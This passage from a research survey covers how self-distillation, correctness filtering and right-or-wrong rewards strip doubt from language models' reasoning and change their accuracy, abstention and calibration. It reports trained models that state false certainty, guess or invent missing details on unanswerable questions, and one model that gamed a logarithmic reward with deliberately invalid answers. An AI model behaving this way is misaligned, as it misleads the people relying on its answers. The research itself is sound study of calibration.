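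| What the model saw besides the problem | Correct | Length in tokens | Doubt words | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| The written solution without the reasoning behind it | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response it had written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution, including the reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

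When the model was given the full solution, its reasoning traces contained 95% fewer doubt words. Much of this drop occurred because the traces were one seventh as long, but the number of doubt words per 1,000 tokens also fell by two thirds.

Kim and colleagues then assembled two training sets of 800 correct responses each. The model wrote the first set unaided, using about 12,000 tokens per response, and the second after seeing the full solution, using about 2,000. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set and averaged its scores over 16 attempts per problem, so these scores are far steadier than the single-attempt scores in the first paper.

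| Test | Before fine-tuning | After unguided traces | After guided traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.79% | 51.04% | 20.21% |
| AIME 2025 | 37.92% | 40.00% | 12.71% |
| AMC 2023 | 89.06% | 87.66% | 57.03% |
| MATH500 | 92.19% | 90.93% | 65.52% |

Fine-tuning the model on its own correct work hardly changed it, so fine-tuning itself can't explain the large drop in the last column. The model trained on guided traces lost more than a quarter of its accuracy on MATH500, which is far too much to be noise on a set of 500 problems.

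The guided traces differ from the unguided ones in more than doubt, though. They are a sixth as long, so the model trained on far fewer tokens of worked mathematics and learned to stop much sooner. They may also contain steps that make sense only given the solution. A model that has been shown the solution can pick the right substitution at once without needing to explain it. When the trained model imitates this without the solution, it is largely guessing but shows no sign of doubt.

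### Learning from a copy that knows the answer

Self-distillation applies the same idea during training. The model attempts a problem unaided, and a copy of it that has seen the solution goes through the attempt and gives its own probabilities for each next word. Training moves the first model's probabilities towards those of the informed copy. If $x$ is the problem, $c$ the extra information and $y_{<t}$ the words written so far, the loss is

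$$\sum_t \text{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\,|\,x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot\,|\,x, c, y_{<t})\bigr),$$

where KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

This can suppress doubt even though nobody has marked doubt as bad. Suppose the unaided model gives "Wait" a 20% chance at some point, while the informed copy gives it 5% because the solution shows that the line of reasoning works. Training then makes "Wait" less likely. Robert and Qader describe the signal for each word as the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, here ln(0.05/0.20), or about −1.4. The signal is positive for words that the solution makes more likely and tends to be negative for words of deliberation. Kim and colleagues found that the two copies' predictions differed more than average on every doubt word they examined, with the difference reaching 6.8 times the average for one form of "Hmm".

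The researchers compared self-distillation with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards responses that score better than the model's other attempts at the same problem, using about 14,000 mathematics problems for both. GRPO raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B's AIME score slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%, and the model used doubt words somewhat more often. After self-distillation with the full solution, the same model lost about 40% of its AIME score. Qwen3-1.7B lost 46% of its score and Qwen3-8B lost 12%. Scores fell less when the informed copy saw the solution without its reasoning.

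In one of their examples, the models had to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the two rows, read as numbers, add up to 999 and the three columns, read the same way, add up to 99. The self-distilled model worked out that the two digits in each column must add up to 9, multiplied 10 × 10 × 10 and answered 1,000. It never returned to the second condition, which leaves only 45 ways. The model trained with GRPO checked its work repeatedly and found all 45. A single example chosen by the researchers proves little, but the error is the kind their theory predicts, in which the steps are valid but a check is missing.

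A feedback loop can make the loss worse. Updating the informed copy during training makes it less hesitant too, so its successor learns from a more confident teacher. In the experiments, even slow updates led to shorter responses and lower scores than a fixed copy did.

To test whether the missing doubt caused the damage, Kim and colleagues also penalised doubt words directly. They used GRPO, with no solution in view, and changed its training signal wherever the model wrote one of the ten words. If $A_t$ is the usual signal, positive for better-than-average responses, they replaced it with

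$$\tilde A_t = \min(A_t, -0.5).$$

A "wait" in a correct solution therefore became less likely, even if the check it introduced had prevented a wrong answer. Responses became shorter and scores fell, though less than under self-distillation.

This is the most direct evidence in either paper that removing doubt lowers accuracy, because it doesn't involve traces that depend on a hidden solution. But the penalty also applies to words such as "check" and "actually" when they express no doubt, and it discourages longer outputs. A run that penalised ten equally common neutral words would show how much of the fall in accuracy comes from disturbing the model's vocabulary. A model can also express more doubt than is useful. Qwen3-8B in its long-reasoning mode wrote fewer doubt words after GRPO, and its contest scores stayed about the same.

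### Narrow tasks

Self-distillation had become known for results that suggest the opposite. Hübotter and colleagues, who developed the version that Kim and colleagues tested, reported that it achieved higher accuracy than GRPO on science questions, tool use and programming, with much shorter responses and fewer doubt words. In chemistry, a model could improve while losing most of its expressions of doubt.

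Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the tasks are. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of six types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights, and the test questions are of the same six types. The 131 programming problems were used for both training and testing. A model trained repeatedly on the same few kinds of problem can learn a procedure for each and has little need to check whether it has chosen the right one. The mathematics contests, by contrast, contain problems unlike those in the training set.

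One experiment tested this explanation by training Qwen3-8B, with its long-reasoning mode turned off, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high training scores and cut responses to as little as an eighth of their length. With 512, it fell behind GRPO even on the training problems. On new contest problems, GRPO's scores rose with the number of training problems, while self-distillation lowered scores most when there were few. These results fit the explanation, but the experiment varied the number of problems, which is only a rough stand-in for their variety.

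A later replication supports the exception and shows its limits. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, trained Qwen3-8B on one subject at a time, with four runs for each. Self-distillation on chemistry raised chemistry accuracy from 41.3% to 77.7%, well above the 68.9% that GRPO reached. But it lowered average accuracy in biology, physics, materials science and tool use by 16.6 points, whereas GRPO raised it by 1.6.

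The programming gains disappeared when Adhinarta and colleagues trained on half of the problems and tested on the other half. Self-distillation lowered the accuracy of three models on the new problems by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points, while GRPO raised it by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6.

Removing hesitation from a chemistry model's training data may therefore be the right choice, provided the model will only ever see the same kinds of question. A curator who tests it only on questions from the same source as the training data will see the gains and miss the damage elsewhere. But Adhinarta and colleagues didn't isolate the removal of doubt as the cause of these losses, since a model that overfits to one subject would also do worse in others.

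### Other explanations for the lost accuracy

Several later studies agree that training on an informed copy can damage reasoning. Robert and Qader cite work by Kaur and colleagues in which models that already reasoned at length had a relative drop in accuracy of up to 17%, while the same information helped models trained to follow ordinary instructions. Kaur and colleagues trace the loss to fewer "forks", points where the reasoning could go more than one way. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) connects its own diagnosis to both findings and intervenes only where the next word is highly uncertain. On this view, a word like "wait" matters because it opens another line of reasoning, and a model could keep using the word after it has stopped exploring alternatives.

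Another explanation, in which doubt plays no special part, is that the guided traces are unfamiliar to the model. *Robust Reasoning via Dynamic Token Selection for Distribution-Aligned Self-Distillation* (2026) measured the probability a small Llama model gave to each word in solutions written with the answer in view. Harder problems had more words with a probability below 40%, and performance fell as such words became more common. Training on them may force a model to imitate text it cannot produce well. Hard problems also lower performance for other reasons, so the correlation is weak evidence that the unfamiliar words caused the drop.

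One of Kim and colleagues' own experiments does not rule this out. They told the informed copy to reason in full and include as much uncertainty as possible. Its traces then averaged 31.4 doubt words, up from 8.8, and the rate more than doubled to about 10 per 1,000 tokens. The model trained on its guidance did slightly better than before but still lost much of its accuracy. The traces may still have contained too little doubt, or doubt written on request by a model that can see the answer may not lead to real checks.

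Adhinarta and colleagues present the strongest challenge to the idea that more information does more harm. They studied a variant in which the informed copy reasons at length and the student does not, and gave the copy the right solution, no solution or the solution to a different problem. When the trained Qwen3-8B could reason at length, its average score on three contests was 65.0% if the copy had seen the right solution, 65.3% if it had seen none and 65.1% if it had seen an irrelevant one, compared with 63.1% before training. Showing the solution did no visible harm. When the student had to answer in its shorter mode, it scored 33.1% with the right solution, 44.6% with none and 33.2% with an irrelevant one. The irrelevant solution lowered the score about as much as the right one, although it contains no information about the answer. Either seeing any finished solution changes how the copy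 writes, or something else about the longer prompt does. Kim and colleagues mainly used a different variant, so both sets of results can be right.

Filtering also leaves confident reasoning on a different set of problems than these interventions do. An instruction or a solution produces confident traces even for problems on which the model would normally hesitate, while a filter keeps only traces in which the model didn't hesitate. Those traces probably come from easier problems or from attempts that went well from the start, so their confidence is more likely to be justified. Imitating them may therefore do less harm, except on the hard problems that the filter mostly removes.

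A strict filter may be unusable on modern reasoning traces. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B wrote an average of 182.5 doubt words per response on the 100 problems above, so discarding every trace that contains one would leave almost nothing. A curator would have to limit the number of doubt words or rewrite the traces, and rewriting is closer to what Kim and colleagues did. A better test of filtering would sample many unaided traces for each problem, keep the least hesitant correct ones and compare them with other correct traces of the same length.

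### Confidence after doubt is removed

A model's calibration stays the same if its confidence falls as much as its accuracy, so lower accuracy alone doesn't show that it has become overconfident. The closest measure of confidence in the two papers is token entropy, which is low when the model puts most of its probability on one next word. In the second paper, self-distillation lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B's average entropy from 0.378 to 0.248, while GRPO raised it to 0.401. Kim and colleagues interpret the drop as a genuine reduction in the model's internal uncertainty.

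The evidence for this is limited. For Qwen3-8B without long reasoning, entropy was 0.100 before self-distillation and 0.099 after, so its uncertainty about the next word hardly changed. The first paper also found that entropy fell at similar rates in correct and incorrect solutions. A model can assign high probability to each next word when its final answer is unreliable, or split probability between two phrasings of an answer it knows. In a test on chemistry questions, *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) found that self-distillation lowers entropy but that a different loss can compensate.

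Hesitation in a trace is also weakly related to the confidence a model states. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 9 whenever they proposed an answer, then checked whether they committed to it. The correlation between rating and commitment was only 0.15, so a trace with less hesitation doesn't necessarily come with higher stated confidence.

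Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, measured stated confidence directly. They had two models give a confidence score after each answer and trained them with the same self-distillation method on science questions and tool use. The informed copy had seen a correct answer, so it tended to report confidence near 100%, and training passed this high confidence on to a model that had not seen the answer.

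| Model and task | Accuracy, before → after | Stated confidence, before → after | ECE after self-distillation | ECE after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 31.0% → 80.6% | 89.7% → 93.5% | 0.157 | 0.169 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 64.7% → 66.2% | 97.1% → 97.3% | 0.298 | 0.304 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | 33.8% → 63.0% | 83.1% → 94.9% | 0.286 | 0.353 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 54.4% → 68.0% | 91.1% → 98.5% | 0.314 | 0.286 |

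In Zhang and colleagues' results, self-distillation raised confidence in every row but raised accuracy more, so the gap between them narrowed. Calibration error was also lower after self-distillation than after GRPO in three of the four cases. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that self-distillation makes overconfidence worse. However, these are narrow tasks on which the method improves accuracy. If confidence rose in the same way while accuracy fell, as accuracy did in the mathematics experiments, the model would be severely overconfident, but none of these studies measured stated confidence in those experiments.

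Zhang and colleagues found that confidence can stop distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. They measured the chance that a right answer has strictly higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as failures. After a related method in which the informed copy saw an expert demonstration, this chance fell from 0.396 to 0.085 for Qwen3-8B on tool use. Average confidence was 99.6%, so nearly every comparison was a tie. For Olmo, the same measure fell from 0.488 to 0.397 on science questions but rose from 0.351 to 0.503 on tool use. They largely fixed such problems by replacing the copy's confidence with the share of the model's own attempts that succeeded, which left accuracy about the same or better.

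Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of doubt wording itself, though it involved no training. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, they had GPT-4.1 remove or rephrase expressions such as "I think" and "maybe" in traces that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B had written for trivia questions, changing as little else as possible. In a separate version, GPT-4.1 cut the detours and kept only the steps that led to the final answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B then read each edited trace and gave its answer and confidence.

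| Reasoning that the model read | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.157 | 0.782 |
| Without doubt phrases | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.154 | 0.837 |
| Without detours | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.179 | 0.734 |
| No reasoning | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.206 | 0.689 |

Removing the doubt phrases left accuracy unchanged but more than doubled the calibration error. The model became overconfident and gave almost every answer either 95% or 65% confidence. Answers at 95% were mostly right and answers at 65% were mostly wrong, so its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than before. On a second, harder set of questions, calibration error rose from 0.195 to 0.262. AUROC, which measures this separation, improved again, but the Brier score got worse.

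Removing the detours did more harm. Calibration error nearly quadrupled and confidence became less useful for ranking answers, even though accuracy held up. The alternatives that a model considers and rejects seem to give it more information about whether its answer is right than its expressions of doubt do. A filter that targets doubt phrases would often remove both, because a word like "maybe" often comes just before the model tries an alternative.

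Adding more hesitation, however, did not reliably improve calibration when Yoon and colleagues appended "Wait," to finished traces to force further thought. The edits also changed only the traces given to the model, without retraining it. The model had learned to rate its confidence after traces full of doubt, so it may have treated the absence of doubt as a sign that the question was easy. A model trained only on traces without doubt would not see this contrast between easy and hard questions, so its confidence could rise on all of them and lose the ranking that survived here.

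## Keeping or rewarding only correct answers

Kim and colleagues trained their models only on responses that had reached the right answer. This kind of rejection sampling also keeps guesses that happened to be right, because it checks only the answer and not the model's grounds for it. It seems harmless because it removes every wrong answer and ignores wording.

### Lucky guesses

Suppose a model has a 25% chance of answering a question correctly, as it would if it picked blindly among four options. If a developer draws eight responses, the chance that at least one is right is

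$$1 - 0.75^8 \approx 0.90.$$

Suppose a model attempts each question eight times and only its correct answers are kept. Of the questions it gets wrong three times out of four, nine in ten will stay in the training set, and the model will learn to assert answers to them. Drawing more samples keeps even harder questions in the set. If the chance of success is 5% per attempt, 34% of questions stay with eight attempts and 96% with 64. Random guesses are less likely to succeed when there are many possible answers. Eight random guesses at a birthday have only a 2% chance of including the right one.

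The weight of lucky guesses also depends on how many correct responses the developer keeps per question. If the developer keeps all of them, a question the model always gets right contributes eight samples, and one it gets right 25% of the time contributes two on average. If the developer keeps only one per question, so that easy questions don't dominate, the two count almost equally.

Higher confidence may be justified on the training questions, since the model has now seen the answers. It is a problem on new questions of the same difficulty, where the model's chance of being right may still be about 25%, but it has learned from examples that put all the probability on one answer.

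Unlike a filter on wording, a correctness filter directly raises token confidence. In the earlier example with 14 right answers in 20 samples, dropping hedges regardless of the answer left Nouakchott at 70%. A correctness filter drops all six wrong answers and raises it to 100%. But it keeps hedged answers that are correct. If a model gets 25 of 100 answers right, and hedges 15 of those and 60 of the 75 wrong ones, the filter keeps the 15 hedged right answers.

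| What the curator removes | Responses kept | Right | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 25% | 75% |
| Hedged answers | 25 | 40% | 0% |
| Wrong answers | 25 | 100% | 60% |
| Both | 10 | 100% | 0% |

When a curator removes only wrong answers, most expressions of doubt remain in the training data, but they no longer indicate a higher chance of error, because every hedged answer that remains is correct. A model could learn from such data that "Maybe it's Nouakchott" is as reliable as "It's Nouakchott".

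When the curator applies both filters, only plain, correct answers remain, even though the model usually got these questions wrong. The questions don't become rare in the training data either, because 57% of them still produce at least one such answer in eight attempts.

### One model trained in three ways

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mixture of mathematics problems. They trained the first by supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning traces from a larger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, keeping only traces with correct final answers. They trained the second by reinforcement learning (GRPO), rewarding only correct final answers.

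The third learned by on-policy distillation. As in self-distillation, the student writes its own response and training moves its next-word probabilities towards a teacher's. But here the teacher is the same larger model, instead of a copy of the student that is given the solution. The teacher's probabilities help correct the student's mistakes and show how uncertain the teacher would be at each point. Training doesn't depend on whether the final answer is right.

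To measure confidence, Li and colleagues took the 20 most likely next tokens at each position and averaged the negative logarithms of their probabilities:

$$c = -\frac{1}{20}\sum_{v} \ln p(v).$$

The score is high when one of the twenty tokens has nearly all the probability. They first computed it before the model had written anything, and used AUROC to measure how well it separated problems the model would solve by majority vote from those it would not. They then averaged the score over each finished trace and compared a vote among all 256 traces with a vote among the tenth with the highest average scores.

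| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all traces vote | Accuracy, most confident tenth vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Fine-tuning on correct traces | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After fine-tuning on correct traces, the model's initial confidence was barely better than chance at predicting whether it would solve a problem. After reinforcement learning, this confidence was a worse predictor than chance on all four tests, so the model tended to start more confidently on problems it would fail. Reinforcement learning did not erase the information about difficulty, though, because reversing the ranking would turn an AUROC of 0.320 into 0.680, higher than any other in the table. The score concerns only the first token of the response,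 so it may partly measure how fixed the model's opening phrase has become.

The order changes once the reasoning is complete. Counting only the answers from the most confident traces in the vote raised the accuracy of the reinforcement-learning model by 5.4 points but lowered that of the other two trained models by about 5 points. In the reinforcement-learning model, right and wrong traces had similar confidence at first, and their confidence diverged once the model had committed to an approach. After on-policy distillation, wrong traces ended up with higher confidence than right ones.

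The model fine-tuned on correct traces did best during reasoning. When Li and colleagues stopped its traces as soon as confidence fell too low, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 18.8% to 26.9% while it used 30% of the tokens. The same training can therefore make a model's confidence more useful at one stage and less useful at another.

The study is weaker evidence about the correctness filter itself, because no copy learned from the teacher's unfiltered traces. The fall from 0.594 to 0.526 could have come from imitating another model's style. Three of the four tests also have only 30 or 40 problems. On the largest, MATH500, the fall was smaller, from 0.613 to 0.580. The experiment also didn't test what happens when a model trains on its own lucky guesses, because any in the traces were the teacher's.

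### Keeping wrong answers and labelling them

Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, tried the opposite of a correctness filter. They had a model answer each question many times, merged answers with the same meaning, and used each answer's share of the samples as its raw confidence. They fitted a curve to map these shares to observed accuracy, then fine-tuned the model on its own answers, each with one of five labels from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence".

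Unlike ordinary rejection sampling, this method marks lucky guesses. A correct answer that appeared in only a quarter of the samples stays in the training set, but usually with a low confidence label, which identifies it as a guess even if the developer discards every wrong answer.

Hager and colleagues also varied how many wrong answers they included, using two small models: Instruct-T5, which had not been trained on the test tasks before, and FLAN-T5, which had.

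| Wrong answers allowed per question | Instruct-T5 AUROC | Instruct-T5 accuracy | FLAN-T5 AUROC | FLAN-T5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.723 | 52.9% | 0.868 | 60.9% |
| 1 | 0.737 | 48.6% | 0.876 | 62.0% |
| 2 | 0.751 | 44.9% | 0.873 | 61.4% |
| 3 | 0.757 | 44.7% | 0.883 | 61.1% |

Training Instruct-T5 on three wrong answers per question raised AUROC by 0.034 but lowered accuracy by eight points, a poor trade for most uses. Fine-tuning makes an example answer more probable whatever label follows it, so the model learned some of the wrong answers along with the uncertainty. This supports the curators' argument that training on a wrong answer does harm even when "I think" precedes it. FLAN-T5 lost hardly any accuracy, perhaps because its earlier training on these tasks had already settled its answers. In their main experiments, Hager and colleagues allowed at most one wrong answer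 per question.

### Right-or-wrong rewards and abstention

Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward works much like filtering for correct answers after every update. It makes lucky guesses more probable and gives "I don't know" no more reward than a wrong answer. Models trained this way should therefore abstain less often, and experiments show that they do.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, but every problem had an answer, so this reply never earned a reward. They then tested the models on word problems that lacked necessary information. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of these before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models declined 1% or fewer after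 training.

In a second run, a tenth of the training problems were replaced with unanswerable versions. OpenAI's o3-mini had written these, for example by deleting a condition or making it ambiguous, and only "I don't know" earned the reward on them. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 85% of the unanswerable word problems and 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, although it had trained only on mathematics. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on school mathematics and from 57% to 50% on a contest, and stayed at 72% on MATH500. The smallest model still declined only 4% of the unanswerable word problems, and needed a much larger share of unanswerable training problems to learn to decline.

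The reward in this second run teaches a particular kind of caution. Let $u$ be the chance that a problem is unanswerable and $p$ the model's chance of solving it if it is answerable. Answering earns $(1-u)p$ on average and declining earns $u$, so declining pays when

$$u > \frac{p}{1+p}.$$

A model with a 90% chance of solving an answerable problem should decline only if $u$, the probability that the problem has no answer, is above 47%. If its chance of solving the problem is 25%, it should decline when $u$ is above 20%, so it should decline more readily on harder problems. But if the model is certain that a problem has an answer, it should still guess, however small its chance of being right. The reward therefore trains the model to recognise questions that nobody could answer, rather than questions that it can't answer itself.

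The 99% figure may also reflect excessive caution. All the answerable tests were in mathematics, so they don't show whether the model would still answer factual questions, such as what the capital of Mauritania is. When the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's problems by hand, about 13% failed, so some of the training data also rewarded the wrong behaviour.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on a much wider range of questions, including more than 35,000 that have no definite answer. One question is how much of a drug to give a dog, when the dose depends on body weight and the weight isn't given. The paper counts responses that express uncertainty or add caveats as abstentions, so these include some answers openly presented as guesses.

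Tülu 3 is an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training, so the stages can be compared. On most kinds of question, the model abstained more often after supervised fine-tuning and preference training, then less often after reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards. Comparing these copies gives better evidence about the reward's effect than comparing finished models, although the last stage also changed the training prompts.

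They also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models these were built from, and found that abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models. This is weaker evidence about the effect of rewards, because both reasoning models had learned by imitating traces from other models. When one of them was given more tokens to reason with, its accuracy improved, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

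The reasoning often contained doubt that the final answer left out, so readers couldn't tell that the answer was a guess. When Kirichenko and colleagues showed the judging model the full trace as well as the answer, it found more expressions of uncertainty, but the tested models still ended with definite answers and sometimes invented the missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but don't decline the unsolvable ones.

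Right-or-wrong rewards can also make the model overconfident. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems and tested it on the 2024 AIME. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its accuracy also improved, so they also measured calibration error using only the groups of answers in which confidence exceeded accuracy. This error rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

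### Adding a Brier term to the reward

If the problem is that a right-or-wrong reward ignores confidence, one remedy is to ask for confidence and score it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $z = 1$ for a right answer and $z = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

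$$R = z - (q - z)^2.$$

They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward works out as

$$p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The second term is zero when the model states its true chance of being right, as with any proper scoring rule. The first term grows with $p$, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 25% chance of being right, the average rewards are as follows.

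| What the model does | Right-or-wrong reward | Reward with the Brier term |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with 100% confidence | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| Answers with 25% confidence | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Gives no answer and 0% confidence | 0 | 0 |

The model no longer gains by presenting a guess as certain, but a guess with honestly stated confidence still earns slightly more than no answer. This holds whenever the guess has any chance of being correct, since $p^2$ is then positive. The reward therefore favours guesses marked as uncertain over both guesses presented as certain and abstentions. A developer who wants the model to decline questions below some level of confidence has to add that rule separately.

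If a logarithmic term replaces the Brier term, an honest answer earns $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ on average, which is negative whenever $p$ is below about 65%. A model would then do better to give an answer it knows is wrong and state 0% confidence, which earns zero. Damani and colleagues produced this failure in a simple game where the model predicted random draws from five options. With the logarithmic term, the model gave an invalid answer nearly every time and its accuracy was zero, compared with 34% with the Brier term. On ordinary questions, the logarithmic term didn't cause this failure, and accuracy was 59.5%. But a reward with only a Brier term and no credit for right answers reduced accuracy on those questions to zero.

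The main experiment used the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, so the model often had to guess. The other six tests in the table cover general knowledge, mathematics and science.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on other tests | ECE | AUROC |
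|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| With the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The right-or-wrong reward lowered calibration error on HotpotQA, but mainly because accuracy rose towards a confidence that was already very high. On the other tests, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration error rose. With this reward, the model's confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). Adding the Brier term corrected most of these problems but lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point. In a separate run on mathematics, the term lowered calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy was 72.7% with it and 72.9% without it.

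The comparison is slightly uneven because the model with the right-or-wrong reward never had to state its confidence during training. Damani and colleagues partly tested for this by asking that model to analyse its uncertainty in the same way, which lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the analysis from the model trained with the Brier term raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09. The analysis therefore reduced calibration error in both models, but by much less than the change in reward did.

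They also tried giving the model half a point for answering "I don't know". Accuracy was 62.1%, but when they asked the model to answer every question, its calibration error was 0.31. This fixed credit only teaches the model whether its chance of being correct is above or below one half.

### When stated confidence stays high

The method works less well on some newer models. In Damani and colleagues' test on Qwen3-8B, the Brier term lowered calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.36 under the right-or-wrong reward to 0.23, and raised AUROC only from 0.53 to 0.58.

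Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that Qwen3-8B and two other recent models stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their responses to mathematics problems, even though many answers were wrong. They argue that reinforcement learning can only reward what a model produces, so a model that almost never states low confidence has few chances to learn that doing so would be rewarded.

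Their proof makes this precise. If the model states confidence value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the push that training gives to that value is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J),$$

where $u_i$ is the average reward for stating it and $J$ is the average reward over all the values the model states. Take a question with a 30% chance of a right answer, and suppose that the model says "95%" in 99 responses out of 100 and "30%" in the other one. The average Brier penalty is 0.63 for the first and 0.21 for the second, so the push towards "30%" is 0.01 × 0.42, or 0.004. If the model said each half the time, the push would be 0.11, about 25 times as strong.

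When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its calibration error fell but its AUROC did not improve. The model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. It had reduced its calibration error mainly by shifting its confidence among a few high values.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a more complete failure. Qwen3-14B's average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 over 437 steps of similar training on trivia questions, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers had tuned these runs only lightly, so the result shows that the method is hard to get working but doesn't rule out that it could work on this model.

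It is also uncertain whether rewarding calibration lowers accuracy. Ma and colleagues found that adding the Brier term to the reward lowered accuracy on the 2024 AIME compared with ordinary GRPO. They argue that calibration and accuracy conflict in an overconfident model. If its more confident responses are also more often right, making confident responses rarer makes right answers rarer too. Damani and colleagues' proof that calibration doesn't reduce accuracy is about the best possible policy, whereas Ma and colleagues' argument is about the direction of a single training step, so both can be true.

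Ma and colleagues reward the reasoning and the confidence separately, and each reward changes only its own part of the response. They score the confidence partly against how often the model answers the same question correctly across several attempts, so a lucky guess no longer counts as full evidence of knowledge. On five mathematics tests, the method matched GRPO's accuracy, was 4.3% more accurate than RLCR, and lowered calibration error from 0.435 in the original model to 0.128.

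Wang and colleagues instead add a stage of supervised fine-tuning, which they call CalibSFT, before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses per question and give each a confidence label halfway between the question's success rate and the response's correctness (100% if right, 0% if wrong). On a question that the model gets right 25% of the time, a right answer gets a label of 62.5% and a wrong one 12.5%. The labels average 25%, the true success rate. If a correctness filter removed the wrong answers, the average would rise to 62.5%.

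Developers can keep wrong answers in the training data without training the model to imitate them. CalibSFT trains the model on the reasoning and answers of correct responses only, but on the confidence labels of all responses. It also balances the labels so that low, medium and high confidence appear equally often. Wang and colleagues tried five reinforcement-learning methods across 16 tests. With every method, models first trained with CalibSFT had lower calibration error and better separated right from wrong answers, with similar accuracy. The trade-off that Hager and colleagues found between accuracy and useful doubt may therefore come largely from imitating the wrong answers.

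## The same models before and after post-training

Some developers release both a base model and its post-trained version. Comparing the two shows how much calibration changes over all of ordinary post-training, of which curation is only one part.

In 2023, OpenAI published an early comparison of this kind for GPT-4, using the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters A to D on part of MMLU. The base model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, but the post-trained model was much less well calibrated. The plots didn't separate the stages of post-training.

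Comparing different models is less informative. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was right on 93% of the medical licensing questions where it gave its answers an average probability of 0.96. GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of the questions where it gave a similar probability. The two models differ in many ways, any of which could have caused the gap.

### Six open models

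Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of six open models. They gave the post-trained versions the same plain prompt as the base models, then tested them again in the chat format, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns. This separates the effect of post-training from the effect of the chat format.

| Model | Accuracy, base → post-trained in chat | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, plain prompt | ECE, post-trained, chat |
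|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

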